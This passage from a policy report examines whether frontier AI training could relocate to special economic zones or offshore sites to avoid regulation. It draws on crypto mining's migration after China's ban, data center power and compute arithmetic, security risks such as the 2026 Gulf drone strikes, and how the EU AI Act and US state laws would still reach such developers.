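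The design would not have worked as described either. With cooling and networking, 10,000 H100s need roughly 10 megawatts. Solar panels might average 50 watts per square meter over day and night, so the barge would have needed about 50 acres of them, plus batteries. Even with enough power, the chips would have taken about a year to reach the Biden order's threshold of 10^26 operations.

Companies are now planning data centers at sea, mainly to find power and avoid disputes on land. *Floating Data Centers Move Toward Infrastructure Scale* (Chernicoff, 2026) describes projects ranging from 30-megawatt barges to 200-megawatt concepts. One developer, Atomarine, advertises platforms connected to shore in coastal waters, where the coastal state's law would normally apply. *Samsung Heavy Floating Data Center* (Voltgrid News, 2026) reported on December 1 that Samsung Heavy Industries had almost finished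 the basic design of a floating center in Texas with two 50-megawatt units. The center had no tenant, and the order depended on a large cloud company signing a lease.

### What a training site has in common with a data haven

Limited bandwidth would be less of a problem for a training site than it was for HavenCo. An online casino has to respond to its customers constantly, whereas a training run can continue for months with little outside contact. A developer can ship the training data in on drives and carry the finished model out the same way. Copying a two-terabyte model would take about four years over HavenCo's satellite link, but half an hour over a fiber link of 10 gigabits per second.

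A frontier AI cluster depends on its suppliers much more than HavenCo did. HavenCo used ordinary servers that anyone could buy and take to the platform by boat. A frontier cluster relies on a few companies for its chips, spare parts and replacements. It also needs far more electricity than a platform or a bunker normally has, and the host state could cut off that supply.

A training site doesn't depend on credit card payments as betting sites did, but it requires billions of dollars in spending before the model earns anything. Most private developers would raise that money from investors and customers in large economies. Courts there could fine the company or order its executives to hand over records, as with the Ohio firm that kept its email on Sealand. They could also reach the engineers, since many would have families or careers in those countries and would want to return, as Cohen did.

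A state-owned and state-funded developer would avoid much of this pressure. The government could keep the model for its own use, pay in its own currency and employ people who rarely traveled, but it would still need to get the chips.

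## Where did crypto mining go when governments banned it?

Bitcoin miners have already moved large amounts of computing hardware abroad because of a change in the law. China banned mining in 2021, when it had almost half of the world's capacity. The industry replaced the lost computing power in about six months. The United States gained the most, many miners in China carried on illegally, and special economic zones took only a small share.

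### Why miners follow cheap power

A bitcoin mining machine combines a batch of recent transactions with a trial number, runs a fixed calculation on them and checks whether the result is below a target. If it isn't, the machine guesses another number. The first miner to succeed adds the batch to bitcoin's public record and receives new bitcoins. WGBH (2018), carrying a report by the American broadcaster NPR, compares the process to a lottery. A miner's chance of winning depends on its share of the hashrate, which is the number of guesses all miners make per second. One exahash per second (EH/s) is 10^18 guesses per second, and the whole network now runs at roughly 1,000 EH/s.

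A miner's guess is worth the same wherever it is made, and sending it takes very little internet capacity. Since miners everywhere can buy similar machines, the price of electricity largely decides who makes money. In the *Cambridge Digital Mining Industry Report*, a 2025 survey by Cambridge Judge Business School, miners reported paying a median of $45 per megawatt-hour, and electricity made up more than 80 percent of their cash operating costs. At that price, a machine that draws 3.5 kilowatts around the clock uses about $1,400 of electricity a year. Doubling the price would add another $1,400 to the cost of running it.

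### China's ban

China banned bitcoin mining in 2021, saying it threatened financial stability and energy conservation, according to LexisNexis' *Bitcoin mining in China rebounds, defying 2021 ban*. China's share of the world's mining had already fallen from 76 percent in September 2019 to 46 percent in April 2021. *Geographic shift* (Rauchs, 2021) reports that the bitcoin network lost 38 percent of its computing power in June 2021, which suggests that most Chinese miners switched off at about the same time. Computing power then grew by 20 percent over July and August, a sign that some of their machines were running again abroad. By late December it had nearly returned to its pre-ban level, and in February 2022 it set a record, according to Cambridge Judge Business School's *Bitcoin mining* (2022).

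| Share of world mining | April 2021 | August 2021 | January 2022 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 16.8% | 35.4% | 37.8% | 36.7% |
| China | 46% | 0% (reported) | 21.1% | 12.2% |
| Kazakhstan | 8.2% | 18.1% | 13.2% | 1.6% |
| Russia | 6.8% | 11.2% | 4.7% | 17.2% |

The first three columns are Cambridge's estimates. The last comes from Hashrate Index, a data service that is owned by the mining company Luxor and uses a different method.

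Kazakhstan borders China and had cheap coal power, so mining grew there first, but it kept growing for longer in the United States. Between August 2021 and January 2022, the network gained about 67 EH/s. Machines reappearing in China accounted for about 40 of that, and American sites added 28. Kazakhstan added only 3, and Russia lost 5. Some of the American growth came from new machines rather than Chinese ones, and nobody counted how many machines moved from China to the United States.

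American electricity was not the world's cheapest, but Alexander Neumueller, lead author on Cambridge's 2025 survey, told Fox Business that the country had the right mix of capital markets and access to energy (*US solidifying itself as bitcoin mining hub*). Foreign owners had to accept American security law. In May 2024, President Biden gave a Chinese-owned miner 120 days to sell its land, which was within a mile of an Air Force base that operates nuclear missiles (Rowe, 2024, *President Biden just shut down a Chinese crypto miner in Wyoming*).

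#### How Cambridge locates the machines

Most miners join pools, which combine their guesses and divide the winnings to give each miner a steadier income. According to the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Methodology*, a few pools record the internet address of each miner that connects and send Cambridge the totals by country. These pools covered 32 to 38 percent of the network, and Cambridge assumes the rest is distributed across countries in the same way. Chinese companies had run most of these pools, so the sample may have overrepresented China.

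A miner can also hide its location by connecting through a server in another country. China's reported share of the world's mining was zero in July and August 2021, then jumped to 22 percent in September. Cambridge Judge Business School doubts that so many machines could have restarted in hidden sites within a month. More likely, some miners never stopped and used foreign addresses until they felt safe. In August, Ireland and Germany together appeared to have 9 percent of the world's mining, although researchers knew of hardly any there. The August figures for other countries probably also include some Chinese machines.

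This problem doesn't affect estimates of the total hashrate, which anyone can make from how quickly miners find new blocks. The speed of its fall and recovery is therefore more certain than where the machines went.

Hashrate Index's *Top 10 Bitcoin Mining Countries of 2026* combines pool data with machine sales and the use of particular mining software. Surveys can also mislead. Cambridge's 2025 survey put 75.4 percent of mining in the United States, but Cambridge's researchers thought the real figure might be closer to 36 percent because American companies were much more likely to answer, CoinGeek reported.

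#### Hidden mining in China

By late 2025 China was again the third-largest mining country, with 14 percent of the world total. LexisNexis attributes this recovery to cheap electricity and a boom in data center construction in some energy-rich provinces. In October, Miner Weekly's *Bitcoin's Shadow Hash in Xinjiang, China* (2025) reported rumors of police raids in Xinjiang, and in December about 400,000 machines there went offline.

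The ban reduced China's share of global mining by about three-quarters, but mining there continued despite the raids. *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* (Philpot, 2026) estimates China's hashrate at about 115 EH/s in June 2026, almost as much as the entire world had in August 2021. Mining machines have become much more efficient since then, so this hashrate now takes far less power.

The United States, Russia and China together now host 66 percent of the world's crypto mining, although it is illegal in China. All three are large countries with a lot of electricity, but only the United States also has courts that a foreign investor would normally trust.

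### Mining inside zones

Georgia, Oman and the United Arab Emirates together had about 7 percent of the world's mining in June 2026. Even if all of it were in zones, those zones would have less than a fifth as much mining as the United States.

#### Tbilisi, Georgia

In 2015 the mining company Bitfury bought 18 hectares on the edge of Tbilisi, the Georgian capital, for 1 lari, about 40 cents. The land's market value was more than $819,000, according to DFWatch, a Georgian news site. The government then made the land a free industrial zone, exempt from value-added, profit and property taxes. The zone was also exempt from most licences and permits and independent of local government, according to Georgia Today's *Tbilisi Free Zone as a Unique Business Environment*. A Bitfury subsidiary ran the zone where the company mined.

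DFWatch estimated that exemption from Georgia's 18 percent value added tax saved Bitfury about $99,000 a month on electricity, assuming the company paid the normal commercial rate. Bitfury's representative replied that the company exported its services and so would not have owed the tax anywhere in Georgia. An auditor and an economist agreed with that reading of the law.

Georgia kept its side of the deal, but Bitfury stopped mining anyway. After the bitcoin price crashed in 2022, the company's electricity use in Georgia fell by more than 99 percent. BM.ge's *Bitfury Sold Tbilisi FIZ* (2023) reported that Bitfury had sold the zone and remained as a tenant with an idle 60-megawatt data center.

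Mining has since returned. Commersant reports that the main user of the old Bitfury site is AI Tech Solutions, which despite its name is on a list of companies that mostly mine cryptocurrency. Mining data centers, most of them in the Tbilisi and Kutaisi free zones, used about 5 percent of Georgia's electricity in 2025, according to Atlas21's *Georgia* (2026). The zones still exempt exporters from every tax except income tax on salaries, according to the investment presentation *Georgia Investment climate and opportunities* (2025). Outside the zones, Georgia began cracking down in June 2026 on illegal mining in Svaneti, a mountain region where households get free electricity (Interfax's *Georgian authorities beginning crackdown on illegal cryptocurrency mining* (2026)).

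#### Rafsanjan, Iran

The Rafsanjan special economic zone in southeastern Iran offered Chinese investors cheap power for a large mining site. Iran International's *Bitcoin Mining In Iran Profitable Only For Chinese, Says Insider* reports that an adviser to President Hassan Rouhani opened the site in 2019 as a "data center". It also cites an Iranian reporter's claim that a military organization was involved. Reports put the site's power use at 175 megawatts, but an electricity bill that CoinDesk describes shows a little under 60.

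When the investors arrived, Iran had no rules on mining and charged them the industrial electricity rate. After they had built the site, the government raised the mining tariff from 482 to 1,930 rials per kilowatt-hour. This was a small version of Vernon's obsolescing bargain. Iranian media said that Chinese miners still paid less than local ones, but the chairman of the joint venture said it was paying 4,000 rials.

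In January 2021 blackouts hit Tehran and other cities. A video of one mining center spread online, and officials closed it within days even though it had a licence, according to Al Arabiya (2021). They also shut about 1,600 others. The telecommunications ministry estimated that mining used less than 2 percent of Iran's energy production. Kaveh Madani, a former deputy head of Iran's environment department, called bitcoin "an easy victim".

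In April the city's member of parliament said mining there would resume (IranWire). The next month Rouhani banned mining nationwide until late September (Sykes 2021, *Blaming its energy usage, Iran bans crypto mining after widespread blackouts*). In June 2022 the government announced another power cut, this time to all 118 licensed mining centers (Blockworks, *Iran Cracks Down on Crypto Miners as Electricity Demand Surges*).

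Illegal mining is harder to measure. In July 2025 an official at Iran's state power company said miners were using nearly 2,000 megawatts (Iran International's *Crypto mining accounts for up to 20% of Iran's power shortage* (2025)). Iran's estimated hashrate of 7 EH/s would have needed less than a tenth of that, even on machines the industry now considers old. Either the miners had far older equipment, they hid their location, or the official exaggerated. After American and Israeli strikes on Iranian military and energy sites in February 2026, the hashrate estimate fell to 2 EH/s.

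#### Salalah, Oman

Oman's Salalah Free Zone, beside a port on the Arabian Sea, allows full foreign ownership and offers tax holidays of up to 30 years. Exahertz opened a large mining center there in 2023 with government support. Oman as a whole had 2.8 percent of the world's mining in June 2026, more than Canada. Its hashrate had fallen 13 percent in three months as low bitcoin prices made older machines unprofitable. Philpot does not link the fall to Omani policy.

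### Power shortages and the backlash

Kazakhstan welcomed miners until its grid could no longer supply them. Its hashrate peaked in October 2021, four months after China's ban. Repeated power outages followed, and a week-long internet shutdown during protests in January 2022 stopped mining altogether. The government raised miners' taxes, rationed their electricity and cracked down on unregistered sites. To supervise the industry more closely, it also made miners sell some of their coins through the Astana International Financial Centre, a zone with its own commercial law. By June 2026 Kazakhstan had dropped out of the top ten mining countries, although it has recently approved new tax exemptions.

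Other governments have reacted similarly. Russia has banned mining in 13 regions that are short of power, according to Atlas21. Ethiopia stopped issuing new power permits to miners in mid-2025 but let those with permits finish building, and its hashrate kept rising until early 2026 (Philpot). In May 2026 Venezuela reaffirmed its ban on all mining, but its hashrate still grew by a fifth between March and June, probably because the state does most of the mining itself.

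These governments were mainly trying to protect electricity supplies for homes and other businesses. An AI data center would face the same pressure, since voters in a blackout are unlikely to care whether a large facility that still has power is mining bitcoin or training a model.

### How AI training differs from mining

Most of the differences make it harder to move frontier training to a haven.

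| | Bitcoin mining | Frontier AI training | Effect on a move to a haven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine supply | Few makers, but a busy second-hand market | Few chip designers, with strong demand for new chips | Harder |
| Export licences | Rarely needed outside sanctioned countries | Needed for American chips in many countries | Harder |
| Network | Machines work separately over an ordinary connection | Chips exchange results constantly over very fast links | Harder to split among small hidden sites |
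| Interruption | Can stop at once, losing only income | Can resume from saved work, but idle chips are expensive | Harder on a weak grid |
| Size of site | From a living room to hundreds of megawatts | Hundreds of megawatts for the largest runs | Harder, since few zones have the power |
| Cost | About $3,000 per machine | $25,000 or more per chip | Harder, since there is more to lose |
| Secrecy | Small sites can hide behind foreign addresses | Satellites can see the site but not its purpose | Harder to hide, but easy to mislabel |
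| Time needed | Must keep running to keep earning | A few months per model | Easier |

Cost matters more than the table suggests because it changes what the owner wants from a country. An H100 chip with its share of cooling and networking draws about a kilowatt, so it uses roughly $400 of electricity a year at the miners' median price. Halving that price would save $200 a year on a $25,000 chip, compared with $700 a year on a $3,000 mining machine. Miners therefore had a strong reason to risk Iran or Kazakhstan for cheap power. An AI developer has much less reason to do so and would care more about getting enough power quickly and keeping it.

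The supply of machines also made the 2021 move easier than a similar move by an AI company would be. Only a few manufacturers make mining hardware, but the University of Cambridge found that resale is a large part of the market. A Chinese miner could ship its machines to Texas or sell them to someone there. Chinese companies make most of the machines, so Washington could not have stopped the move by refusing export licences.

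An AI developer could accept a less reliable host than a crypto miner would, because a training run that finishes in six months leaves a model its owner can use for years, even if the site then closes. A mine earns income only while it runs. A developer might also pay far more for electricity if it were moving to escape a ban on training rather than to save money.

Some mining sites are already becoming AI data centers. Publicly traded miners have announced more than $70 billion in contracts for AI and similar computing, according to Philpot. One of them, Bitfarms, plans to stop mining within two years and convert a site in Washington state (Bloomberg's *Bitfarms to Wind Down Bitcoin Mining to Focus on AI Data Centers* (2025)). An owner who converts a site keeps the land and the grid connection but needs new chips, cooling and networking, and usually backup power. Ethan Vera, Luxor's chief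 operating officer, told Philpot that miners can power down instantly when electricity is scarce, "something the AI capacity replacing them can't yet do".

Mining sites in zones could also be converted to AI computing. Bitfury's old 60-megawatt site in Tbilisi has enough power for about 60,000 H100s, which could complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in roughly two months. A run the size of GPT-6 Astra's would take them most of two years.

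## Could a zone power, connect and protect a frontier training site?

Bitfury's old site in Tbilisi has enough power for a training run above the American threshold, but the largest AI campuses now draw a gigawatt or more, at least 16 times as much. To host one, a zone would have to find that power, keep the machines connected and repaired, and protect them from thieves and, since March 2026, from drones. The zone could be far from the people who use the finished model.

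### Distance from users

An AI model in a voice conversation has to answer before the pause becomes awkward. Light travels through fiber cable at about 200,000 kilometers a second, so a round trip to a data center 10,000 kilometers away takes at least a tenth of a second. One such delay hardly matters, but if software calls the model 50 times in a row for one task, the delays add up to at least five seconds. The law also requires some hospitals and banks to keep their data in their own country.

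No customers wait on a training run, and it needs little communication with outside systems. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) therefore treats training as far less tied to a location than inference. Some inference can also run far from its users, such as an overnight job that summarizes a million documents.

Between training runs, developers can use the same chips to serve customers, but a remote site would be less useful for this. McKinsey expects this work, known as inference, to use more energy than training from 2027, although research by Epoch AI and an electricity industry institute found the trend unclear.

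### How big a site does a run need?

A simple formula gives the number of chips:

chips = FLOP ÷ (FLOP per second per chip × utilization × seconds)

Utilization is the share of a chip's top speed that the training run achieves. It is below 100% because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from other chips.

A 100-day training run of 10^26 FLOP, the threshold in the three American state laws, would draw about 40 megawatts on chips about as fast as an H100. Each chip performs at most 10^15 FLOP per second, so at 40 percent utilization it completes about 3.5 × 10^21 FLOP in 100 days. The run therefore needs about 29,000 chips, each drawing 1.4 kilowatts including servers and cooling.

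The number of chips and the power needed depend on the assumptions. At 30 percent utilization, the run needs 39,000 chips and 54 megawatts. A developer willing to wait 200 days could use a site half the size. A run at the European Union's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, which is a tenth as high, would need 2,900 chips and 4 megawatts.

OpenAI's main campus in Abilene, Texas, is an example of a current frontier site. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* estimates that the last two of its eight buildings started operating around November 1, 2026. The computing equipment draws 824 megawatts, and cooling and other overhead bring the total to about one gigawatt. The campus cost about $31.2 billion. It has the computing power of 1.02 million H100s, but probably contains closer to 400,000 chips because newer chips are faster.

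With the same assumptions as before, Abilene could perform 3.5 × 10^27 FLOP in 100 days. It would pass the American threshold in three days and complete a run the size of GPT-6 Astra's in about four weeks. Developers can go faster by using less precise numbers, which the chips process twice as fast.

A zone could therefore host a training run above the legal threshold with about one twenty-fifth of Abilene's power. At Abilene's cost per unit of computing, the smaller site would cost about $900 million, or 3 percent of what Abilene costs. A model trained there would fall under the strictest state rules on frontier AI but would still be far behind the best models.

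The gap is also growing. Epoch AI found that the computing capacity of the largest single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. At that rate, a zone that matched the largest site today and then stopped building would have a quarter of the largest site's capacity 14 months later.

### What the hosts could supply

Roatán, where Próspera is located, could not power even the smaller site without new generators. CARILEC's *CE Journal* (2021), a magazine for Caribbean utilities, lists four 7-megawatt propane engines and 4 megawatts of wind power on the island, with solar panels and batteries to follow. The island's utility ordered another 25 megawatts of propane generation in 2024, according to SAMPOL (2024), the Spanish company building the plant. A 40-megawatt site would use three-quarters of the combined output of the old and new propane engines. A training run at the European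 threshold would need only 4 megawatts, which one of the older engines could supply.

Mainland Honduras has a bigger grid but no spare capacity. Rodriguez (2026) reports in *Enee enfrenta déficit de potencia firme para la demanda de 2027* that it has 2,073 megawatts of firm capacity (power it can count on), against projected demand of 2,289 megawatts in 2027. A campus like Abilene would raise that demand by more than two-fifths. Proceso Digital's *Sequía y red obsoleta agravan crisis eléctrica y exigen reformas* (2026) describes a long drought and an outdated transmission network running at its limit. In those conditions, supplying even 40 megawatts to a foreign company could become an election issue, as crypto mining did elsewhere.

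The other hosts have much larger grids.

| Host | Electricity supply or demand | Share for a 40-megawatt site | Share for a one-gigawatt campus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roatán | About 53 MW of propane engines, including the 25 MW ordered in 2024 | 75% | About 19 times the total |
| Honduras | Projected demand of 2,289 MW in 2027 | 2% | 44% |
| Johor | Peak of about 20 GW on the peninsular Malaysian grid | 0.2% | 5% |
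| Abu Dhabi | 5.6 GW from the Barakah nuclear plant alone | 0.7% | 18% |
| Patagonia | Peak of about 30 GW for all of Argentina | 0.1% | 3% |

These shares make Johor and Patagonia look easier to power than they are, because a national grid can have plenty of power but no transmission line to the site. Patagonia's main attraction is wind and gas that a developer could use on site. Green Capital's planned $3 billion data center there would be much smaller than Abilene. If the price includes chips, it would pay for about 80 megawatts of computing equipment at Abilene's cost per megawatt. It might be enough for 400 megawatts if the tenant supplies the chips, since chips and other computing equipment make up about four-fifths of the cost of a modern AI data center.

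#### Speed matters more than price

That cost share comes from Bank of America research cited in *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment. The study models the lifetime value of a 100-megawatt AI data center in ten countries. In the United States, opening a year late costs the owner about $550 million, compared with $441 million if the price of electricity doubles and $338 million if the owner loses typical state tax breaks. The model relies on public data and many debatable assumptions, so the ranking of these costs is more reliable than the amounts.

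A zone's usual offer of low taxes is therefore worth less than a quick connection. The United Arab Emirates is fastest, at about 22 months from approval to running chips, because officials can tell state-owned utilities to put AI first. The United States takes about 24 months and Germany 42.

A zone with a weak grid could build its own gas plant, as many American developers do. But large turbines now take two to three years or more to arrive, and the manufacturer GE Vernova has sold out through 2028. Large transformers take more than two years in North America. A small zone would compete with buyers in Texas for the same equipment, probably with a smaller order and a weaker credit rating. On-site gas also becomes harder to rely on at gigawatt scale.

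Some American companies already choose sites where they can get power permits faster. xAI put gas turbines for its Memphis campus just across the state line in Mississippi, possibly to get approval sooner, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*.

### Where the largest clusters are

Phillips-Robins and colleagues report that the United States had about three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing in 2025, while China had 14 percent and the European Union less than 5 percent. Cloud services are spread a little more widely. In a 2024 count cited by Gomes (2026) in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins found public cloud regions with GPUs in 30 countries, but nearly half of those regions were in China and the United States.

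The five largest sites that Epoch AI tracks are all American, whether ranked by power or computing capacity. The table compares the top three with some of the larger sites in Asia, using the same 40 percent utilization as before and assuming that one developer has each site to itself.

| Site | Location | Capacity in H100-equivalents | Days for 10^26 FLOP | Days for 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
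| Colossus 2 | Tennessee, United States | 1,475,000 | 2 | 20 |
| Stargate Abilene | Texas, United States | 1,019,000 | 3 | 28 |
| New Carlisle | Indiana, United States | 818,000 | 4 | 35 |
| DayOne Nusajaya | Johor, Malaysia | 280,000 (April 2026) | 10 | 103 |
| Alibaba Zhangbei | Hebei, China | 130,000 (January 2026) | 22 | 223 |
| Oracle Batam | Batam, Indonesia | 84,000 (May 2026) | 34 | 344 |
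| Huawei Horinger | Inner Mongolia, China | 81,000 | 36 | 357 |

Two of these sites are in places with special economic rules. Batam is an Indonesian free-trade zone across the strait from Singapore, and its Oracle data center could pass the American threshold in about five weeks. DayOne's site is at Nusajaya, which has one of the Johor–Singapore zone's industrial parks, and could in principle complete a run the size of GPT-6 Astra's in a little over three months. So a zone can already get close to the frontier if it is next to Singapore, connected to a large grid and able to buy American chips, which depends on export licences.

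Neither site is known to have trained a frontier model. Several customers may share them, and much of the computing may be inference. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* says its power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80 percent of the time. Epoch AI's database covered 44 percent of the world's AI computing in September, according to *AI data centers*, so it may be missing some large sites, especially in China.

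Abu Dhabi is trying to catch up, but OpenAI's planned campus there had no computing power online in late November. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE* projected that the campus would have its first 200 megawatts in December 2026 and a gigawatt by January 2028, at a cost of $37.9 billion. Epoch AI also projects that Meta and Microsoft will complete American sites of about 1.6 and 2.3 gigawatts during 2028.

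Developers can also spread a training run over several sites, so a zone might contribute to a frontier run without hosting all of it.

### Fiber, cooling, staff and spare parts

An ordinary fiber connection would be enough for most of the data. A link of 10 gigabits per second can deliver 100 terabytes of text in less than a day. Ten petabytes of video would take three months over the same link, but the developer could install a faster one or ship the data on drives. A zone on an island would also benefit from a second cable. If an anchor cut the only one, the chips could continue training, but engineers abroad could no longer monitor them.

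In the Carnegie model, the extra cooling needed in a hot climate lowers the lifetime value of a 100-megawatt data center by about $60 million compared with Finland, roughly a ninth of the cost of a year's delay. Water may be a harder problem than heat on a dry coast or a small island, where a data center could compete for it with homes and hotels.

Building the site requires grid engineers, electricians and liquid-cooling specialists, and a small zone would have to bring in most of them. The Gulf states have built whole cities with workers brought in from elsewhere. Once the site is running, researchers can work from anywhere, but technicians have to be there to replace broken parts.

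Meta reported in 2024 that training its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, 148 of them caused by faulty GPUs. At that rate, a 29,000-chip site would have nearly five GPU faults a day. Many faults need only a restart, and the run can resume from a saved copy, but some chips have to be replaced. A developer in Texas can get replacements by truck, while one in an uncooperative zone would need a large stock of spares or a supplier willing to keep sending them. Smuggled chips would probably have no warranty.

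### The March 2026 strikes in the Gulf

On March 1, 2026, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates, and a nearby strike damaged a third in Bahrain. Iran was responding to a major American and Israeli attack. Amazon reported structural damage and power loss, and its fire suppression systems caused water damage.

Cloud companies divide a region into "availability zones", groups of data centers that are meant to fail independently. Iranian drone strikes took two of the three zones in Amazon's Emirati region offline (Tom's Hardware, *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*). The same article cites the Uptime Institute's view that this was the first confirmed military attack on a large cloud company. The strikes disrupted about 60 Amazon services (The Record, *Iranian drone strikes hit Amazon data centers in Gulf, disrupting cloud services*), and banks and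 payment companies had outages (Kahn 2026, *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*).

These were ordinary cloud sites. A strike on a training site would disrupt fewer people at first, and a developer that kept saved copies of its model elsewhere might lose only a few hours of training. But the developer would need another cluster of the same size to continue, and few exist. An attacker could also stop the training without destroying the chips, by hitting the electrical transformers and cooling equipment, which are often outdoors and can take years to replace.

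Iranian state media said the Revolutionary Guards targeted the Bahrain site because it supported American military and intelligence work. Iran has also publicly threatened OpenAI's Abu Dhabi campus. A zone in a neutral country might not be safer, because a site training a powerful model would attract more attention than most cloud data centers, and few small states have much air defense.

#### Insurance and loans

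Many commercial insurance policies exclude war. Phillips-Robins and colleagues at Carnegie cite an estimate that the price of war insurance in the Gulf rose nineteen-fold after the fighting began, to $5 million for $100 million of coverage. Insuring all of Abu Dhabi's planned OpenAI campus at that rate would cost about $1.9 billion, if anyone offered that much coverage. For the longer term, they assumed yearly premiums of 0.5 percent of a site's total capital cost, chips included, in a short war and 1 percent in a long one. For the same campus, that would be about $190 million or $380 million a year.

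By one estimate, a data center in the Emirates is worth about 3.5 percent more than an American one in peacetime. A short war that caused a six-month delay would make it worth 1.7 percent less than the American one, and a long war 7.8 percent less. These losses are large, but they might not discourage a developer that expected a new law to stop its training runs at home.

A lender to a site in a zone would also want to know that it could seize the chips and sell them if the developer stopped paying. That requires a court whose orders people follow and a government that will let the lender export them. A bank could rely on both in Texas, but at Próspera it would first have to ask whether the zone's courts still legally existed. A rich government could solve the problem by paying for the site itself, though it would then have more say over what happened there. Gulf sovereign wealth funds have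 already invested in AI infrastructure.

### Theft and the Brookings study

The most valuable thing in a training site is the model, which fits on a hard drive. A thief who copied it would save the cost of training it. Foreign intelligence services could steal it through the network, bribe a technician or tamper with equipment before it reached the site. They could also secretly alter the model. Thieves could also take the chips. Brookings notes that standalone H100s and H200s are portable enough to smuggle, while Cerebras's WSE-3, a single chip the size of a dinner plate, is much harder to steal.

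The host government is a risk as well as a source of protection. It may have the legal power to demand data from the company or require changes to its operations. Even a friendly government could use an expensive site as leverage in a trade or diplomatic dispute.

Brookings published its study in August 2026 at the start of a nine-month project, so it mostly sets out questions and does not estimate how likely each risk is. Google's charitable arm funds the project, and Google has an interest in its findings. The study accepts that some AI infrastructure will be abroad, and says the useful question is which kinds of computing can go to which countries, and on what conditions. It treats overseas inference as a smaller risk than a concentration of training sites that would be slow to rebuild, and compares that concentration to the world's dependence on Taiwan for advanced chips.

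It is more pessimistic about physical safety. A treaty can settle who has jurisdiction over a data center, but no host state can promise that a missile will not hit it. Underground buildings, drone jammers and air defenses are expensive and may not stop repeated attacks by cheap drones or protect the power lines outside the fence.

Brookings discusses American companies that have the US government's support. A developer that moved abroad to avoid American oversight would probably have less protection. American intelligence agencies could warn a company in Texas that foreign spies were targeting it, but they would have little reason to help a developer that had left. Private guards can keep out burglars and protesters, but they can't do much about a foreign intelligence service or the host state's own soldiers.

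## What could a developer escape by moving training to a zone?

A developer that accepted these risks would escape its home state's planning and energy rules as soon as it built abroad. It would escape much less AI law if it kept selling the finished model in Europe and the United States, because that law depends mainly on who the developer is and where its customers are.

### Grounds for jurisdiction

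International law lets a state regulate something if the state has a recognized connection to it. Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2026) apply the main grounds for jurisdiction to data centers in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*

The strongest is *territory*. Malaysia may regulate a data center in Johor, whoever owns it.

Under the *nationality* principle, a state may also regulate its own citizens and companies abroad. Since 1977, for example, American law has forbidden American companies to bribe foreign officials anywhere. The CLOUD Act of 2018 requires American companies to hand over data under a warrant even if the server is in another country. Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold explain in *AI regulation* that Congress passed it after an appeals court ruled that Microsoft did not have to give the FBI emails stored in Europe.

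A state can also claim jurisdiction over conduct abroad that has substantial *effects* at home. Antitrust authorities rely on this ground. If foreign manufacturers meet in Zurich to fix prices and American buyers pay more as a result, the United States can prosecute them.

*Access to the market* is a use of territory, since the sale happens inside the country. But a state can make the sale depend on how producers elsewhere made the product. California bans the sale of pork from pigs whose mothers lived in very small pens. The US Supreme Court let the ban stand in 2023, although farmers in other states raise nearly all the pork Californians eat.

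Several governments may claim authority over the same data center, but a claim doesn't guarantee control. California can make rules about a training run in Johor, but it can't send an inspector there without Malaysia's consent. To enforce them, it has to act against people, money and customers within its reach.

The company that runs the data center gives governments another connection to training done in a zone. Richardson and colleagues collected 775 existing and planned data center projects outside the United States. American companies operated 18 percent of the projects, which accounted for 48 percent of total investment. Among projects described as being for AI, the American share of investment was 56 percent. These investment shares could be higher, because the researchers found no named operator for projects worth 36 percent of the total. The figures are approximate because the researchers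 stopped collecting data in 2024 and used announced investment as a stand-in for computing capacity.

A developer that rents chips from Amazon or Microsoft in a zone deals with a second company that the US government can regulate. The government could require that company to keep records of large training runs or to cut off a customer. To avoid this, the developer would need a data center with a non-American operator.

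### An American company that trains in Johor

Suppose a San Francisco company with $5 billion in annual revenue uses 10^27 FLOP to train a model in the Johor–Singapore zone. It then sells access to customers in Europe and the United States.

**The EU AI Act** would apply, because Article 2, as amended in 2026, covers anyone who places a general-purpose model on the EU market, including providers based outside the EU. The European Commission generally treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. The Johor model would use 10,000 times that much compute, which is also well above the 10^25 threshold for the strictest duties.

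These duties have applied since August 2, 2025, the date given in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025). Without entering the building in Johor, the Commission can ask for access to the model, order the company to withdraw it from the market, and fine the company up to 3 percent of its worldwide revenue, or $150 million in this case.

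The EU's AI Act has a weakness in its timing, because it excludes research, testing and development that take place before a model goes on the market. A company that plans to sell in Europe still has to prepare during training, because it must later show how it assessed the risks. But if something goes badly wrong during training and the company abandons the model, it may never have to explain to the Commission what happened.

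**California's SB 53**, in force since January 2026, would also apply. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers anyone who has trained or started to train a frontier model, and its definition includes no condition on where the chips are. The San Francisco company would have to publish a safety framework, report critical safety incidents within 15 days and regularly send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its own use of the model.

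The company would have a better argument if it moved its headquarters to Texas. California courts presume that the state's laws do not apply outside its borders unless the legislature indicates otherwise. The company could also invoke the dormant Commerce Clause, a constitutional doctrine that limits a state's power to burden interstate trade. The pork ruling makes that argument harder to win, at least for a company that sells to Californians.

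**New York's RAISE Act** would apply from January 2027 because the company would deploy the model partly in New York. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that California's law has no such territorial condition, and that the condition may help New York defend its act against a Commerce Clause challenge.

Under the amended text from the New York State Senate (2026), developers must report an incident within 72 hours, and large ones must file a disclosure statement. A privately held developer must name everyone who beneficially owns at least 5 percent of it, which makes it harder to conceal ownership through the kind of offshore chain that Nussbaum described. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

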